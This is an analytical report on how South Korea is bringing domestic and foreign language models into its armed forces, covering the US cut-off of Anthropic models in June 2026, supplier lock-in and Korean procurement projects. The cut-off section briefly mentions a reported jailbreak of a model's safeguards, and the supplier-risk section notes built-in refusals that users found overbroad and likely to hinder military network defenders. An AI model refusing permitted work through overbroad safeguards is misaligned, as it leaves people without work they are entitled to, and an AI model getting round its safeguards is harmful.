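The keynote speaker, Eugene Choi, heads the Korean office of Shield AI, an American company that makes software for autonomous military aircraft. He sees military AI as a contest over who can get from seeing to deciding first. In his view, an army gains the advantage if its machines can keep observing and acting at machine speed after the enemy has jammed GPS and cut communications. Cho Kyu-tae, head of the AI lab at the Korean arms maker LIG D&A, added that a country that waits too long to try its systems will fall further behind the global leaders.

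Kang Dong-gwan of Hanwha Aerospace said the need was urgent because a drone on maritime patrol may have thousands or tens of thousands of targets in view, too many for people to analyse one by one. Kim Min-sung of the Korean company MakinaRocks wanted a shared platform that would let the armed forces gather new data when tactics change, retrain a model on it, check the result and redeploy it. Without one, each weapon would come with its own AI, which would have to be updated separately and slowly.

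All the speakers quoted in the report work for companies, and two of the companies, Shield AI and Anduril, are American. Ignoring nationality suits these two, because a ministry that judged only by speed might well choose a foreign product that is already in service. But government figures also argue for speed. Kwak Ki-ho, who runs the AI institute of the state's Agency for Defense Development, told a forum in July that future wars will depend on how fast an army can connect its data and run scattered weapons as one force. He called the AI transformation of defence, or "defence AX", a matter of survival, according to *미래전 승패는 무기 아닌 데이터…국방 AX, 선택 아닌 생존의 문제* (정, 2026). Yoo (2026), in *AI's battlefield rise from Ukraine to Iran driving South Korean defense overhaul*, reported in March that some officials compared AI's potential as a deterrent to that of nuclear weapons. That comparison is a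 reason to adopt AI quickly, but not to prefer a Korean supplier.

Those who put domestic models first reply with Choi Eun-soo's tank engine example, arguing that speed gained with someone else's technology lasts only as long as the owner allows it. Those who put speed first can answer that a Korean model provides no protection while it is stuck in procurement. If the ministry chose a model at the start of a three-year programme and replaced it only at the end, it would field a model several generations old.

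The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they are often talking about different products. France bought access to a general model supplier, while the speakers at the National Assembly mostly discussed drones and their onboard software. A drone that works without any connection doesn't stop when a supplier shuts down a data centre, although it may still need the supplier's licences, parts and updates. The choice between foreign and domestic products is hardest where the foreign one is clearly better today but a Korean one might catch up. Nobody in the debate has published a comparison that would identify those cases.

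The two sides mostly agree on procurement. In *[AI 리더스] 김득화 펀진 대표 "국방 무기 경쟁력, 획득 속도가 관건* (이, 2026), Kim Deuk-hwa, chief executive of the defence AI company Funzin, called the procurement rules the most urgent problem and wanted the soldiers who buy weapons to feel free to try something new. *[현장] 국방 AI도 '풀스택'…"예산·소요제기 체계 바꿔야* (이, 2026) reports an argument made at an August seminar on defence AI that the ministry must change how it sets budgets and defines requirements if it wants infrastructure, data and command systems that work together. Naver's executives also complain about long procurement cycles. If they are right, preferring Korean models would change who wins the contracts but might not bring anything into service sooner.

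Park Ji-hwan, who runs the Korean AI reliability company ThinkforBL, objected at the July conference to putting speed first and leaving reliability for later. Park said it is risky to assume that a system is safe because a human commander approves what the AI recommends. People tend to trust a machine's suggestions (automation bias), so commanders need to see the grounds for a recommendation and the alternatives to it, and someone must be able to audit the decision afterwards. Park's company stands to gain from such requirements, but the point applies equally to Korean and American models. The response at the conference was to pursue speed and reliability together. Cho, who had urged immediate action, also wanted state support for costly field trials.

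### Whether a state can plan a Mistral

Lee Jung-woo's main objection in Bizhankook concerns where a company like Mistral comes from. Lee wrote after President Macron's state visit in April 2026, when Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat beside the chairman of Samsung Electronics at the banquet. Digital Today reports that Mensch also met South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee on 3 April. Lee supports sovereign AI and accepts that national infrastructure is the right direction. But the government was pursuing this by selecting companies for its independent foundation model project, a state programme to build domestic models, and Lee doubted that France offered a precedent for that approach.

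According to Lee, researchers who had trained at Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral on their own initiative, and the French government put a "strategic umbrella" over the company only after the market had recognised their ability. The army's contract, which Lee does not mention, fits this sequence. Investors led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML put €1.7 billion into Mistral, at a valuation of about €12 billion, three months before the ministry concluded the framework agreement, so France had good reason to expect its supplier to survive.

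The objection is weaker against a programme that selects existing companies than against one that creates a company from nothing. Naver, for example, was a large business long before it sold anything to the army. Lee also says the French state played a substantial part by investing in research, attracting the AI laboratories of large foreign companies to Paris and making it easier for people who worked there to start businesses. A Korean official could fairly answer that this was planning too, though slower and less direct. Lee, a partner in a start-up accelerator, asks whether Korea's "soil" is good enough and leaves the question open.

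The state has least control over what happens to a company after it succeeds. Jang reported in June that Aleph Alpha, a German sovereign AI start-up, was to merge with Cohere. Chang described the deal as Cohere's acquisition of a German company. A ministry that had chosen Aleph Alpha because it was German would soon have had a partly Canadian supplier. If Seoul wants domestic models in order to keep control, its contracts will have to specify what happens when a supplier changes ownership.

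## How dependence on an AI supplier arises, and what a domestic model changes

A change of ownership is only one way a military can lose control of AI it has paid for. Whose machines run the model often matters more than whether it was bought abroad, but the case for domestic models is partly right to assume that most of these losses come from buying abroad. The strongest evidence for that assumption comes from June 2026, when the US government cut off foreigners' access to two American models in a single day.

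### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell citizens from foreigners, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its other models kept working.

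Accounts of the reason differ. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details, and that it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. *Top-Tier AI Forced to Shut Down 3 Days After Launch* (Lee, 2026) relays a Washington Post account that the White House had approved 111 institutions for early access and then discovered about 50 more on the list. One was a South Korean mobile carrier that US officials suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic revoked its access before the general ban. This part of the story comes from an unnamed White House official.

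The order alarmed Seoul because several Korean organisations had just joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving vetted institutions early access to Mythos to find and fix flaws in their software. *US export controls on Mythos* (Shin, 2026) names Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA). They had joined about ten days earlier and had their credentials but had not yet begun to use the model actively, so the order took away a capability they were about to gain. None of the four is a military body, and there is no report that a Korean defence system stopped working.

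Ha Jung-woo, a former AI secretary to the president, wrote that such things "can keep happening at any time" and that countries need their own capabilities as well as global cooperation. ZDNet Korea concluded on 14 June that membership of an international programme does not guarantee access, because a foreign government can change its policy.

The way access returned supported that conclusion. *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스5' 빗장 풀어…"100여 곳에 허용* (이, 2026) reported that on 26 June the US government let about a hundred organisations use Mythos 5 again, after critics had warned that so broad a ban could weaken America's lead in AI. These were American organisations that the government had approved. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment"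 with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). But Mythos 5 returned to American institutions first. On 1 July, iNews24 reported that neither the science ministry nor SK Telecom knew when the Korean partners would get it.

Some of Seoul's anxiety predates this order. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) presents the government's planned cybersecurity model as a response to the American clampdown, but *Government Responds to 'Mythos Security Shock'* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that the government announced such a model in May. The concern then was what attackers might do with a model like Mythos, and in June there was the added concern that Korean defenders might have to do without it.

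Some Koreans concluded that they needed several suppliers, not necessarily including a Korean one. Park Se-jun, who heads the security company Theori, told the news agency Newsis that the ban had exposed the limits of depending on one model. Theori leads Project Canopy, a group that checks public software for flaws using several models and can continue with the others if one becomes unavailable. Park wants the group to cut the time from finding a flaw to fixing it from 90 days to about seven.

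### Five ways to lose control

A decision by the supplier's government is the fastest way to lose access to a model. Officials can make that decision even if the customer has done nothing wrong, and everything that relies on the supplier's hosted service then stops. In June, a US order had this effect within hours. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The order made no exception for allies, though it covered only two models and lasted less than three weeks. This single case gives little idea of how often to expect a cut-off.

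The supplier can also refuse a particular use while keeping the rest of the service running. The contract may exclude that use, or the developer may have trained the model to decline certain requests. A built-in refusal takes effect immediately, while a dispute over contract terms may last months. Anthropic acknowledged in its June statement that many users found Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse too broad. Military network defenders would probably run into such safeguards often, since they ask many of the same questions as attackers. Disputes over use can also arise with a domestic supplier. Anthropic is an American company, and its dispute with the Pentagon left it on what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls a Pentagon blacklist.

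Foreign authorities can obtain a customer's data without interrupting the service, and the customer may never find out. They do this by ordering the supplier to hand it over, for example under the American CLOUD Act. How much they could get depends on how much the supplier keeps. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable to be retained for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get round the safeguards. A report that an officer pasted into the service could therefore still be there weeks later. This shows only that there would be something to seize, and a documented case of authorities seizing an allied army's data would be much stronger evidence.

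A supplier can change a model without withdrawing it. According to RANE (2026), Anthropic announced when Fable 5 returned that the model would fall back to another, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. A ministry that had tested its software with Fable 5 would now get some answers from Opus 4.8. The change takes effect overnight, but the customer may notice only after repeating the tests. Suppliers also retire old models, usually with notice, and the customer then has to test a replacement whether or not it wanted one.

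Dependence on imported chips causes harm more slowly because, as with Asgard, a ban on sales would leave the installed machines running. The Korean editorial *US AI export controls are real* (이, 2026) notes that US restrictions made the most advanced chips hard for China to get, yet Chinese companies still built a thriving AI industry with low prices and open models. A chip embargo evidently slows a country's AI development without stopping it. But China has a huge domestic market, and a smaller country might cope less well.

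Cloud services can fail much faster than chips. Amro Awad (2026), an engineer at the University of Oxford, found that Britain has substantial computing capacity within its borders, but that foreign companies own most of it and operate it through a "control plane", the software used to start, stop and configure machines remotely. Anyone who controls this software can in principle shut down a computer in London from another continent.

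### The warning from the Alan Turing Institute

In October 2026, George Williamson, the new head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI research institute, made a similar argument in an interview with the Guardian. He said the country should not "depend solely" on systems that it cannot inspect or control, or that others could restrict or switch off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). He named defence, national security, critical infrastructure and healthcare as fields that already use AI, and said political or commercial pressure could interrupt access.

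The word "solely" matters because Williamson wants Britain to have some AI that it can use without asking permission, but did not call for it to give up foreign models. He accepted that the institute cannot match the budgets of the big laboratories and proposed smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. He has an institutional interest, since the government, the institute's main funder, had demanded a change of direction, and he has made national resilience the institute's main focus.

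The Korean outlet AI Post gave a stronger version of the warning. Its headline put quotation marks around the claims that dependence on foreign AI is a "security disaster" and that systems will be paralysed if America flips the switch. Neither phrase appears in the remarks quoted in the article or in those Stan quotes. AI Post also made the British worry more concrete by adding that Washington had reportedly asked leading laboratories to suspend British testing of unreleased models until an American institute had finished its own review.

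Other British researchers had already raised much the same concern with Parliament. In July, a House of Commons committee warned that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026). In a University of Surrey white paper, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski suggest a different remedy from the Korean one. They consider it nearly impossible for Britain to compete head-to-head with the United States and China, and advise it to run the strongest models locally, as protection against a "foreign kill switch", rather than attempt a frontier model of its own.

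### One classified report, four arrangements

An example can show how much of the risk comes from the supplier's nationality and how much from where the model runs. The example and table are the author's analysis.

Suppose a South Korean staff officer wants a one-page summary of a 30-page classified report. The officer's computer sends the full text to a machine that runs the model, and that machine sends back the summary. Whoever operates the machine can in principle read the report or stop the job.

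(a) With an American model on a foreign cloud, the report leaves the country and an American company processes it. Most defence ministries would forbid this for classified text, so this case is mainly a baseline. An officer who relied on Fable 5 would have had to switch to another model on the morning of 13 June.

(b) The ministry uses an American model in a national data centre, so the report now stays in South Korea. But if an American company operates the centre, as Awad found is usual in Britain, that company controls the data and a US warrant can reach it. An order like the one in June would also apply, since it covered foreign nationals wherever they were. The ministry could reduce both risks by having its own staff run the centre without any outside connection, but the American developer would have to hand over the trained parameters of a closed model, and Washington would have to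 allow it.

(c) The ministry runs a foreign open-weight model on its own machines. It downloads the parameters once, and after that no outsider can read the report, change the model or turn it off. The remaining risks come from the licence and the training. In November the Chinese company Baidu left South Korea out of the regions where it permits use of its new model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base. Kim reports that the restriction also covers models derived from this one, and even their output. A ministry that ignored the licence could still run the model, but it would be in breach, and its contractors might refuse to help. Training can also slant a summary. Williamson complained that Chinese models give distorted answers about recent Chinese history, which would matter a good deal if the officer's report were about China.

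(d) The ministry runs a domestic closed model on its own machines. No foreign government can order the supplier to stop, unless the supplier has foreign owners or relies on foreign technology, and the report stays under Korean law. The company can still exclude some uses in the contract, let the licence run out or stop supporting the version the ministry has tested.

| Failure | (a) American model, foreign cloud | (b) American model, national data centre | (c) Foreign open-weight model, ministry's machines | (d) Domestic closed model, ministry's machines |
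|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's government restricts access | Remains, within hours | Remains | Affects new versions only | Not a foreign risk |
| Supplier refuses a use | Remains | Remains | Partly: licence terms and built-in refusals | Partly: contract terms and built-in refusals |
| Foreign law reaches the data | Remains | Remains while an American company controls the data | Removed | Removed |
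| Supplier alters or withdraws the model | Remains | Remains | Removed for the copy the ministry holds | Partly: at updates or when the licence ends |
| Chips or cloud come from abroad | Both | Both | Chips only | Chips only |

Moving the American model into a national data centre changes very little if an American company runs the centre. Most of the improvement comes with (c), when the ministry runs the model itself, which does not require a Korean developer. In one respect (c) is better than (d), because the ministry's copy of an open-weight model cannot expire.

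The main advantage of a domestic supplier is more secure access to later versions. If a foreign developer stops publishing its parameters, or its government bans publication, the ministry's copy will keep working but slowly become outdated. A Korean company would be under Korean law and better placed to keep adapting the model on classified machines. These are good reasons to want a domestic supplier, but they have little to do with a sudden cut-off, the danger that dominated the debate in June.

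The French agreement seems closest to (d), though some of Mistral's models are open-weight. With a domestic open-weight model, the ministry could keep its copy indefinitely and still call on a local developer.

### Imported chips and the gap in ability

All four arrangements need foreign chips. South Korea is a leading maker of memory chips, but the processors that run large models still come mostly from American companies. Mistral has the same problem on a larger scale. In August it announced plans for up to one gigawatt of computing capacity in Europe by 2030, and *미스트랄, '유럽 AI 주권' 승부수…유럽판 AWS 노리나* (장, 2026) notes that the plan depends on securing enough processors, electricity and data-centre space. Mistral also began offering a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, on its own infrastructure, so customers that buy from a European supplier may not get a European model.

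Domestic models may also be weaker. In mid-June, the performance tracker Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first, followed by OpenAI and Google, with several Chinese companies in the middle tier, according to 이's editorial. Stanford University's AI institute ranked South Korea third among countries, behind the United States and China, but the editorial still placed it well behind the leaders. The editorial gives no scores, and its June ranking is old by December. In July, analysts told Park that South Korea continued to lag in AI software, computing capacity and large-scale training.

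How much the gap matters depends on the task. A somewhat weaker model on a secure machine may be good enough for an officer who needs a report summarised. The gap matters more in the search for unknown software flaws, because an attacker with a stronger model may find them first. The Korean organisations wanted Mythos for this kind of work.

The choice between a stronger foreign model and a weaker domestic one depends partly on when outages happen. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, or roughly 5% of a year. By the author's rough calculation, if every day's work were equally valuable, one such outage a year would do less harm than using a domestic model that was 10% less useful all year. But an army needs a model more on some days than on others, and an outage in the first week of a war could do more harm than years of slightly worse summaries. An army could use the stronger foreign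 model for unclassified work and keep a weaker one on its own machines as a reserve, provided that staff used the reserve often enough to know its faults.

### Lock-in to a national company

An army that buys only Korean models can still become dependent on one company. ZDNet Korea published an article on this problem on 5 December 2026, eleven months after it had called for faster adoption of domestic models. Kim explains that a defence system also needs software, cloud services and data management around the model. If only the company that built these can maintain them, the army will have no one to do so when that company closes or ends support.

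The article's main example comes from a policy forum two days earlier, where Kim Pil-su, an executive at Naver Cloud, called for "sovereign tech". He meant control of all the technologies needed to run a model, not just the model. An army should be able to move its data to another system and restore its services after changing supplier. Kim proposed a common platform for defence AI, so that if one company could no longer do the work, another could take over.

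It is a good test of independence, but Naver Cloud has an interest in the answer, since it might hope to build or run such a platform. The platform would make it easier to replace a model but could make it harder to replace the operator, because every other supplier would have connected its products to the platform. The army would need to own the specifications of the connections, be free to appoint another operator, and have people who understand the system. At the defence AX centre that opened in Pangyo, south of Seoul, in October, military staff develop and test the technology alongside companies and universities, partly so that the army can run its systems itself.

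The French procurement agency, the DGA, is trying to deal with lock-in through its contracts. According to La Lettre, it is reviewing its clauses to force suppliers to adopt open architectures, into which the ministry can fit AI from start-ups and AMIAD. In an open architecture, the connections between the parts of a system are documented and available to other companies. Without one, the builder of a ship's combat system may be the only company able to add a new AI model to it, and can set the price. France already buys much of its equipment from French companies, so the review suggests that national suppliers alone have not given the ministry the freedom it wants.

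Even with open connections, changing language models would take work, because the ministry cannot simply transfer one model's fine-tuning to a competitor's model. If the contract lets the ministry keep the documents, the example answers and the tests it used to judge the results, a new supplier could repeat the fine-tuning on its own model, and the ministry could check whether the replacement is as good. If the old supplier keeps them, the ministry has to start again, even if both companies are French or both are Korean.

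## How South Korea is bringing domestic models into its armed forces

South Korea's defence ministry has yet to face this kind of lock-in. By August 2026 it had received one large domestic language model and picked a preferred bidder to build another, but no public report describes either in everyday use by the forces. Korean coverage presents company plans, statements of intent and paid projects side by side, although they commit the ministry to very different things.

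South Korea's armed forces adopt a civilian model in roughly six steps. A national programme selects the model, and its developer reaches an agreement with the defence ministry. Engineers adapt the model to military documents and hardware, then install it on a network with no outside connection. Soldiers test it, and the ministry places an order. The sequence can vary. In the largest Korean language-model project so far, the ministry offered money before anyone had built the model.

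On 18 November 2025, South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, chaired a review of defence AI with about 30 officials, including the vice chiefs of staff of each service. The Defense Ministry's summary, *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025), lists its plans. In the short term, the ministry would use AI for administration, set up "AX hubs", train specialists and run a scheme called AX-Sprint to turn AI applications into products quickly. In the longer term, "AI policy staff" would support the minister and "AI combat staff" would help commanders in the field. Ahn's main reason was that South Korea has fewer and fewer troops, and AI is supposed to make up for some of the loss. The summary doesn't include a budget or the names of any suppliers.

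### Selection and the SK Telecom agreement

The science ministry runs the independent foundation model project and scores competing teams in stages. The mobile carrier SK Telecom unveiled its entry, A.X K1, on 28 December 2025. SK Telecom (2025) described the 519-billion-parameter model as the first Korean model of its size. Three teams passed the second stage in August 2026. *'독파모 평가 1위' 이어 '모두의 AI'까지…SKT, 정부 AI 사업서 '존재감'* (안, 2026) gives SK Telecom 70.6 points, the start-up Upstage 69.9 and LG AI Research 69.0.

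The 1.6-point gap between first and third place is small. One part of the evaluation tested Korean-language ability and reliability, and a model could do well on that without having been trained on military documents such as operations orders. The defence ministry therefore has a reason to consider a selected model, but little evidence of how it will handle military work.

Before that result, on 14 May, SK Telecom signed an MoU with the defence ministry, the first attempt to use a model from the project in defence. According to SK Telecom's *SKT-국방부, AI 협력 맞손… ‘국가대표 AI 모델’ 국방 최초 도입* (2026), the two sides would develop and test a defence version of the model, collect and share open data on defence, and arrange access to the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train and run large models. Digital Today reports that the science ministry also signed, and that the defence ministry's plan for a specialised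 foundation model had become one of the national AI projects.

That status probably explains why the defence ministry will provide GPU resources to SK Telecom, as Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom and Ministry of National Defense Introduce National AI Model* reports. In an ordinary cloud contract, the supplier provides the computing power and the customer pays for it, so the ministry's contribution looks more like support for research than a purchase.

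The agreement is also narrower than some headlines suggest. *SK Telecom, defense ministry team up to develop military AI model* (Kang, 2026), a Yonhap news agency report, described an AI model "tailored for military use", while SK Telecom's own English release gave the aim as AI transformation in "defense administration". The data the two sides agreed to share is also open. A model trained on published regulations might help a clerk draft a supply request, but it would not learn about classified plans.

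### What the ministry has received

*SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨* (안, 2026) reports that SK Telecom had supplied A.X K1 to the defence ministry in three quantised versions. The article draws on an early August interview on the company's website with Kim Tae-yoon, who runs foundation models at SK Telecom.

Quantisation stores each of a model's parameters with fewer bits, so that the model fits on fewer chips. It usually reduces accuracy somewhat. At 16 bits each, 519 billion parameters take up about 1,040 gigabytes, which is more than a dozen 80-gigabyte chips can hold. At 4 bits they take up about 260 gigabytes, which would fit on four such chips with a little room to spare. These are the author's figures, and the precision of the three versions is not public. A.X K1 uses only 33 billion of its parameters at a time, which saves computation but not much memory, since the machine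 normally has to keep all of them loaded. The memory requirement would matter a good deal to an army that wants to run the model at a base with one small server.

On the public record, A.X K1 is closer to military use than any other Korean foundation model. It has been selected, its developer has an agreement with the ministry, and the ministry has the model's files. It is unclear what happened next. Kim said that in defence and other sensitive fields the model runs on the customer's own closed systems and confidential data stays inside them, but this is the company's general rule and doesn't show which military offices are running the model. There is also no published test result or order.

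By the time of the interview, SK Telecom had already replaced A.X K1 with A.X K2, which has 688 billion parameters. The company says the new model scores 32.2 percentage points higher on average across 14 benchmarks, and wants to supply it to the ministry as well. If the company's figures are right, the ministry's model was well behind its developer's best within three months of the MoU. A commercial customer might get the new version overnight, but on a closed network someone has to bring in the new files, install them and repeat the tests.

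### A paid project for the command system

The closest thing to a binding purchase is a different project, in which SK Telecom was on the losing side. The defence ministry wanted a consortium to develop AI for command and control between September 2026 and February 2030 for 24.2 billion won (very roughly €14 million). The July ZDNet Korea article *국방 LLM 개발…LIG D&A·한화시스템 컨소시엄 맞붙는다* (이, 2026) described the two bids. LIG D&A led one, with partners including Samsung SDS, SK Telecom and LG AI Research. Hanwha Systems, a defence electronics company, led the other with Naver Cloud.

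On 3 August Kang Seong-jeon of the Electronic Times reported in *242억원 '국방 특화 LLM' 사업 한화·네이버클라우드 컨소시엄 우협 선정* (강, 2026) that Hanwha Systems and Naver Cloud were the preferred bidder. A preferred bidder negotiates first, and the buyer can usually turn to the runner-up if the talks fail. Kang opens by saying that Hanwha's consortium won the project, which will probably prove true, but no signed contract has been publicly confirmed. The result shows how little an MoU guarantees, since SK Telecom had signed one with the same ministry less than three months earlier.

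In the first part of the project, the consortium builds a general defence language model and a second model for joint operations. In the second, it collects battlefield data from the joint chiefs of staff and other bodies, and converts the data to common formats so that the models can learn from it and search it. If a coastal radar, a drone camera and a patrol all detect the same boat but record its time and position differently, a model may count three boats. Somebody has to reconcile these records before the model can give a commander useful advice, and this may well be the harder half of the work.

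Lee lists the planned uses as following and predicting battlefield events, assessing threats, proposing responses, and recommending and assigning weapons. The ministry intends to build the result into the Korean military's command and control system, KCCS. The project is much closer to combat than the administrative work in SK Telecom's MoU, and it resembles the French command software Arcadia more than a general right to use Mistral's models.

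It is less clear whose model the forces will get. Lee had heard that both consortia planned to use EXAONE, LG AI Research's model. If that plan survived, Naver Cloud, which promotes its own HyperCLOVA X as sovereign AI, would be helping to build the army's command software on the model of a competitor from the losing consortium. EXAONE is also Korean, so the project would still meet the ministry's wish for a domestic model. But if the army expects Naver's engineers to maintain the software, it should find out what rights they have to LG's work.

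### Naver Cloud, NC AI and the aircraft maker

Naver Cloud and NC AI, the AI company of the games group NC, have both approached the military directly. Neither is among the three teams that passed the second stage of the civilian project. Naver Cloud set up its defence task force in June under its chief executive, Kim Yu-won, and presented its plan for military data centres at a seminar in Daejeon on 10 June. Lee Gyu-lee reported in the Korea Times that the company wants to link the forces' central data centres to small ones at frontline bases, on ships and in mobile command posts. If the enemy cut the connection to the centre, the AI on a ship would keep working with the data it had.

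This is a company's proposal, and no order for such centres is publicly known. The ministry is also not a party to a 6 July agreement between Naver, Naver Cloud and Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI), which makes military aircraft. According to *네이버·KAI, 방산 AI 파운데이션 모델 개발 협력...독자 기술로 '소버린' 구현* (최, 2026), the three will develop a foundation model for the defence industry and a platform for future combat systems. The air force may one day buy an aircraft that uses what they develop.

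At its September seminar, Naver Cloud also showed a simulation of AI steering a drone. Its engineers had built the simulation within weeks of entering the field. Sung Nak-ho, who leads the company's work on large models, said tests on a real aircraft were under way and seemed to be going well. 최 notes that the company did not disclose the type of aircraft, who was testing it or the schedule, so outsiders cannot check his account.

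NC AI's position is firmer, though its product is different. The state's Agency for Defense Development chose NC AI and Hyundai Rotem, which makes tanks and robots, for a research project on modular battlefield robots and a simulator to train them. NC AI will build the "world model", which predicts how physical surroundings change when a machine acts. Before a robot crosses a ditch, for instance, the model would estimate whether it will tip over. Engineers can then train the robot in simulation and damage fewer real ones, provided the simulated ditch behaves like a real one. The project aims in part to narrow the gap between simulation and reality.

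In March NC AI presented a small world model. The company says the model came close to Nvidia's Cosmos on 18 core tasks with about a quarter of the GPUs that the best global models need. That would suit an army short of chips. As far as is known, the tasks were not military. The reports do not give the value of the agency's project.

### Separated networks, scattered data and slow procurement

The Korean sources largely agree on what holds adoption back, and they do not treat the quality of Korean models as a main problem. One obstacle is that the forces' networks are not connected to the internet. At a June seminar co-organised by the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a state think tank, Lee Joo-ho of MakinaRocks argued that closed networks with limited computing power need a layer of software between the machines and the AI services. This layer would manage data, training and updates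 on site, because the developer cannot do so from outside. Lee's company sells such software, but the handover of A.X K1 shows that the difficulty is real.

Scattered data came up even more often. Han Jeong-ho reported for ZDNet Korea that the speakers at the June seminar named data stored in separate "silos" as one of the biggest obstacles. Jeon Seung-hyun, chief technology officer of the Korean company SIA, used the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System as an example. He said its core is the way it combines satellite, sensor and operational data, though many people think it is a language model such as Claude. If he is right, replacing a foreign language model with a Korean one would change little for a commander whose radar and satellite data are still in different systems.

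Secrecy adds to the problem. The ministry's existing AI platform, which dates from 2023, lets developers work with ordinary data on logistics, personnel and finance, but much of the data from weapons and command systems is classified and therefore largely out of the platform's reach. In July the ministry and the National Information Society Agency published draft specifications for an upgrade, budgeted at about 21.4 billion won, that can handle military secrets. According to Kang Seong-jeon in the Electronic Times, the plan includes more GPUs, a searchable catalogue of data from the army, navy and air force, tools for training and running models, and stricter access controls.

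The platform had no supplier in July because draft specifications are published before a call for bids. The work should take about 15 months from signature, so even if the contract is signed in October 2026, the platform would be ready only around January 2028, well over a year after the command-system project is due to start. Hanwha Systems and Naver Cloud may therefore have to prepare some classified data by other means, and the ministry could pay for the same work twice.

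A quicker remedy is to let companies use the data on site. In its October report to the National Assembly, the ministry promised to open five AX hubs within the month: one for the joint chiefs of staff in Yongsan, two for the army in Pangyo and Daejeon, one for the navy and marines in Busan, and one for the air force in Yangjae. The Financial News reports that each hub has a secure zone where soldiers and civilians can work together on defence data, and that the ministry planned to finish extending access to private companies in December. The hubs would address Naver Cloud's complaint about the lack of real military data if the services put useful data in them.

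Procurement is harder to fix, because models change faster than the military buys them. SK Telecom went from A.X K1 to A.X K2 in about seven months. At that pace, six generations would appear during the 42-month command-system project. The ministry could reduce the problem by letting the consortium switch to newer models during the project, but whether the terms allow this is not public.

Yu Kyung-bum of Naver Cloud criticises the habit of building separate machines, models and applications for each project, which leaves the forces with little they can reuse. The ministry's current efforts partly repeat this, with one model from SK Telecom, another under development for the command system, and a data platform on its own schedule. The approach has some advantages, since using several suppliers makes lock-in less likely and nobody yet knows which Korean model will do best.

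Sohn Dae-kwon, a professor at Inha University who chaired the June discussion, wanted the government to act as an "orchestrator" that connects data, platforms and standards and leaves innovation to companies. The ministry has taken some steps towards this. It has created a defence AI planning bureau, whose director attended the SK Telecom signing, and an assistant minister post, so that one part of the ministry can coordinate AI from purchase to operation.

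### The bill and the budget

Lawmakers received a defence AI bill in January 2026, and in October the ministry still aimed to have it passed by the end of the year. The bill's stated purpose is to make AI safe and reliable throughout development and use. 오 describes the September plan as combining the law with sovereign AI, data and infrastructure. A law could settle who may use classified data for training, or who is responsible for a faulty recommendation. Passing it would not provide the military with any software, so reports that list it beside contracts make the programme look further advanced than it is.

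유 puts the defence AI budget for 2027 at 361 billion won, roughly half of one per cent of the government's proposed defence spending of about 73.3 trillion won for that year. The command-system project will cost about 7 billion won a year on average, or 2% of the AI budget. Most of the money must be going to other things, presumably drones, computing equipment and research, so a large AI budget is weak evidence of large purchases of language models. The budget has still attracted companies, including the telecoms group KT, which has set up its own defence task force.

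### The cybersecurity model

The June cut-off of Mythos made a Korean model for finding and repairing software flaws more urgent. In July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised one by the end of 2026. Telecompaper's *South Korea plans sovereign cybersecurity AI model by year-end* says developers would train an existing sovereign model on security data. The project is civilian, and the announcement did not mention the armed forces, although military network defenders would be obvious users.

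The timetable looks doubtful. The science ministry accepted applications until 26 August and planned to choose one consortium, according to *LG CNS, '사이버보안 특화 AI' 도전장⋯SKT·네이버클라우드와 3파전?* (최, 2026). The winner gets 256 B200 chips from the American company Nvidia for ten months. Even with the earliest possible start, that period would end in the summer of 2027, so anything released by December would have to be an early version.

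SK Telecom and Upstage, rivals in the main project, applied together with nine security companies. LG and Naver Cloud were preparing their own bids. *SKT·업스테이지, '사이버 보안 특화 AI' 개발 맞손…보안 9개사 참여* (서, 2026) reports that under the SK Telecom bid, Korea University and Soongsil University would test the model's performance and safety independently of its developers, which is a sensible arrangement. No similar arrangement is public for the command-system project or for France's agreement with Mistral.

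### How the Korean stage compares with the French

France moved from a statement of intent with Mistral in March 2025 to a framework agreement in December, about nine months later. South Korea would match that pace if SK Telecom's MoU led to a similar agreement by February 2027. For now it is behind France, because French services have a supplier, agreed terms and a way to place orders, while no Korean company is known to have a comparable agreement covering the whole defence ministry.

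| Effort | Kind of commitment | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| France: Mistral | Framework agreement, value undisclosed | In force since December 2025 |
| SK Telecom: A.X K1 | MoU | Three compressed versions delivered by August 2026 |
| Hanwha Systems and Naver Cloud: command system | Paid project, 24.2 billion won | Preferred bidder, August 2026; signature not confirmed |
| NC AI and Hyundai Rotem: robots and simulator | Research project, value not reported | Selected as contractor by June 2026 |
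| Platform for classified data | Planned purchase, about 21.4 billion won | Draft specifications, July 2026 |
| Naver and KAI: defence-industry model | Agreement between companies | Joint development agreed, July 2026 |
| Naver Cloud: military data centres | Company proposal | Presented in June 2026 |
| Cybersecurity model | Civilian state project, 256 GPUs | Consortia bidding, August 2026 |

The Korean command-system project is easier to judge from outside than the French agreement because its price, dates, purpose and losing bidder are public. If the contract is signed, it will also commit the ministry to a particular piece of work, which a framework agreement does not. South Korea is paying for a system that may take until 2030 to finish, while France can order existing models now and decide later how to use them. The French approach suits an army that wants to experiment in many offices,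 but the Korean one may be better for a command system, since most of the effort goes into connecting data that no ready-made model comes with.

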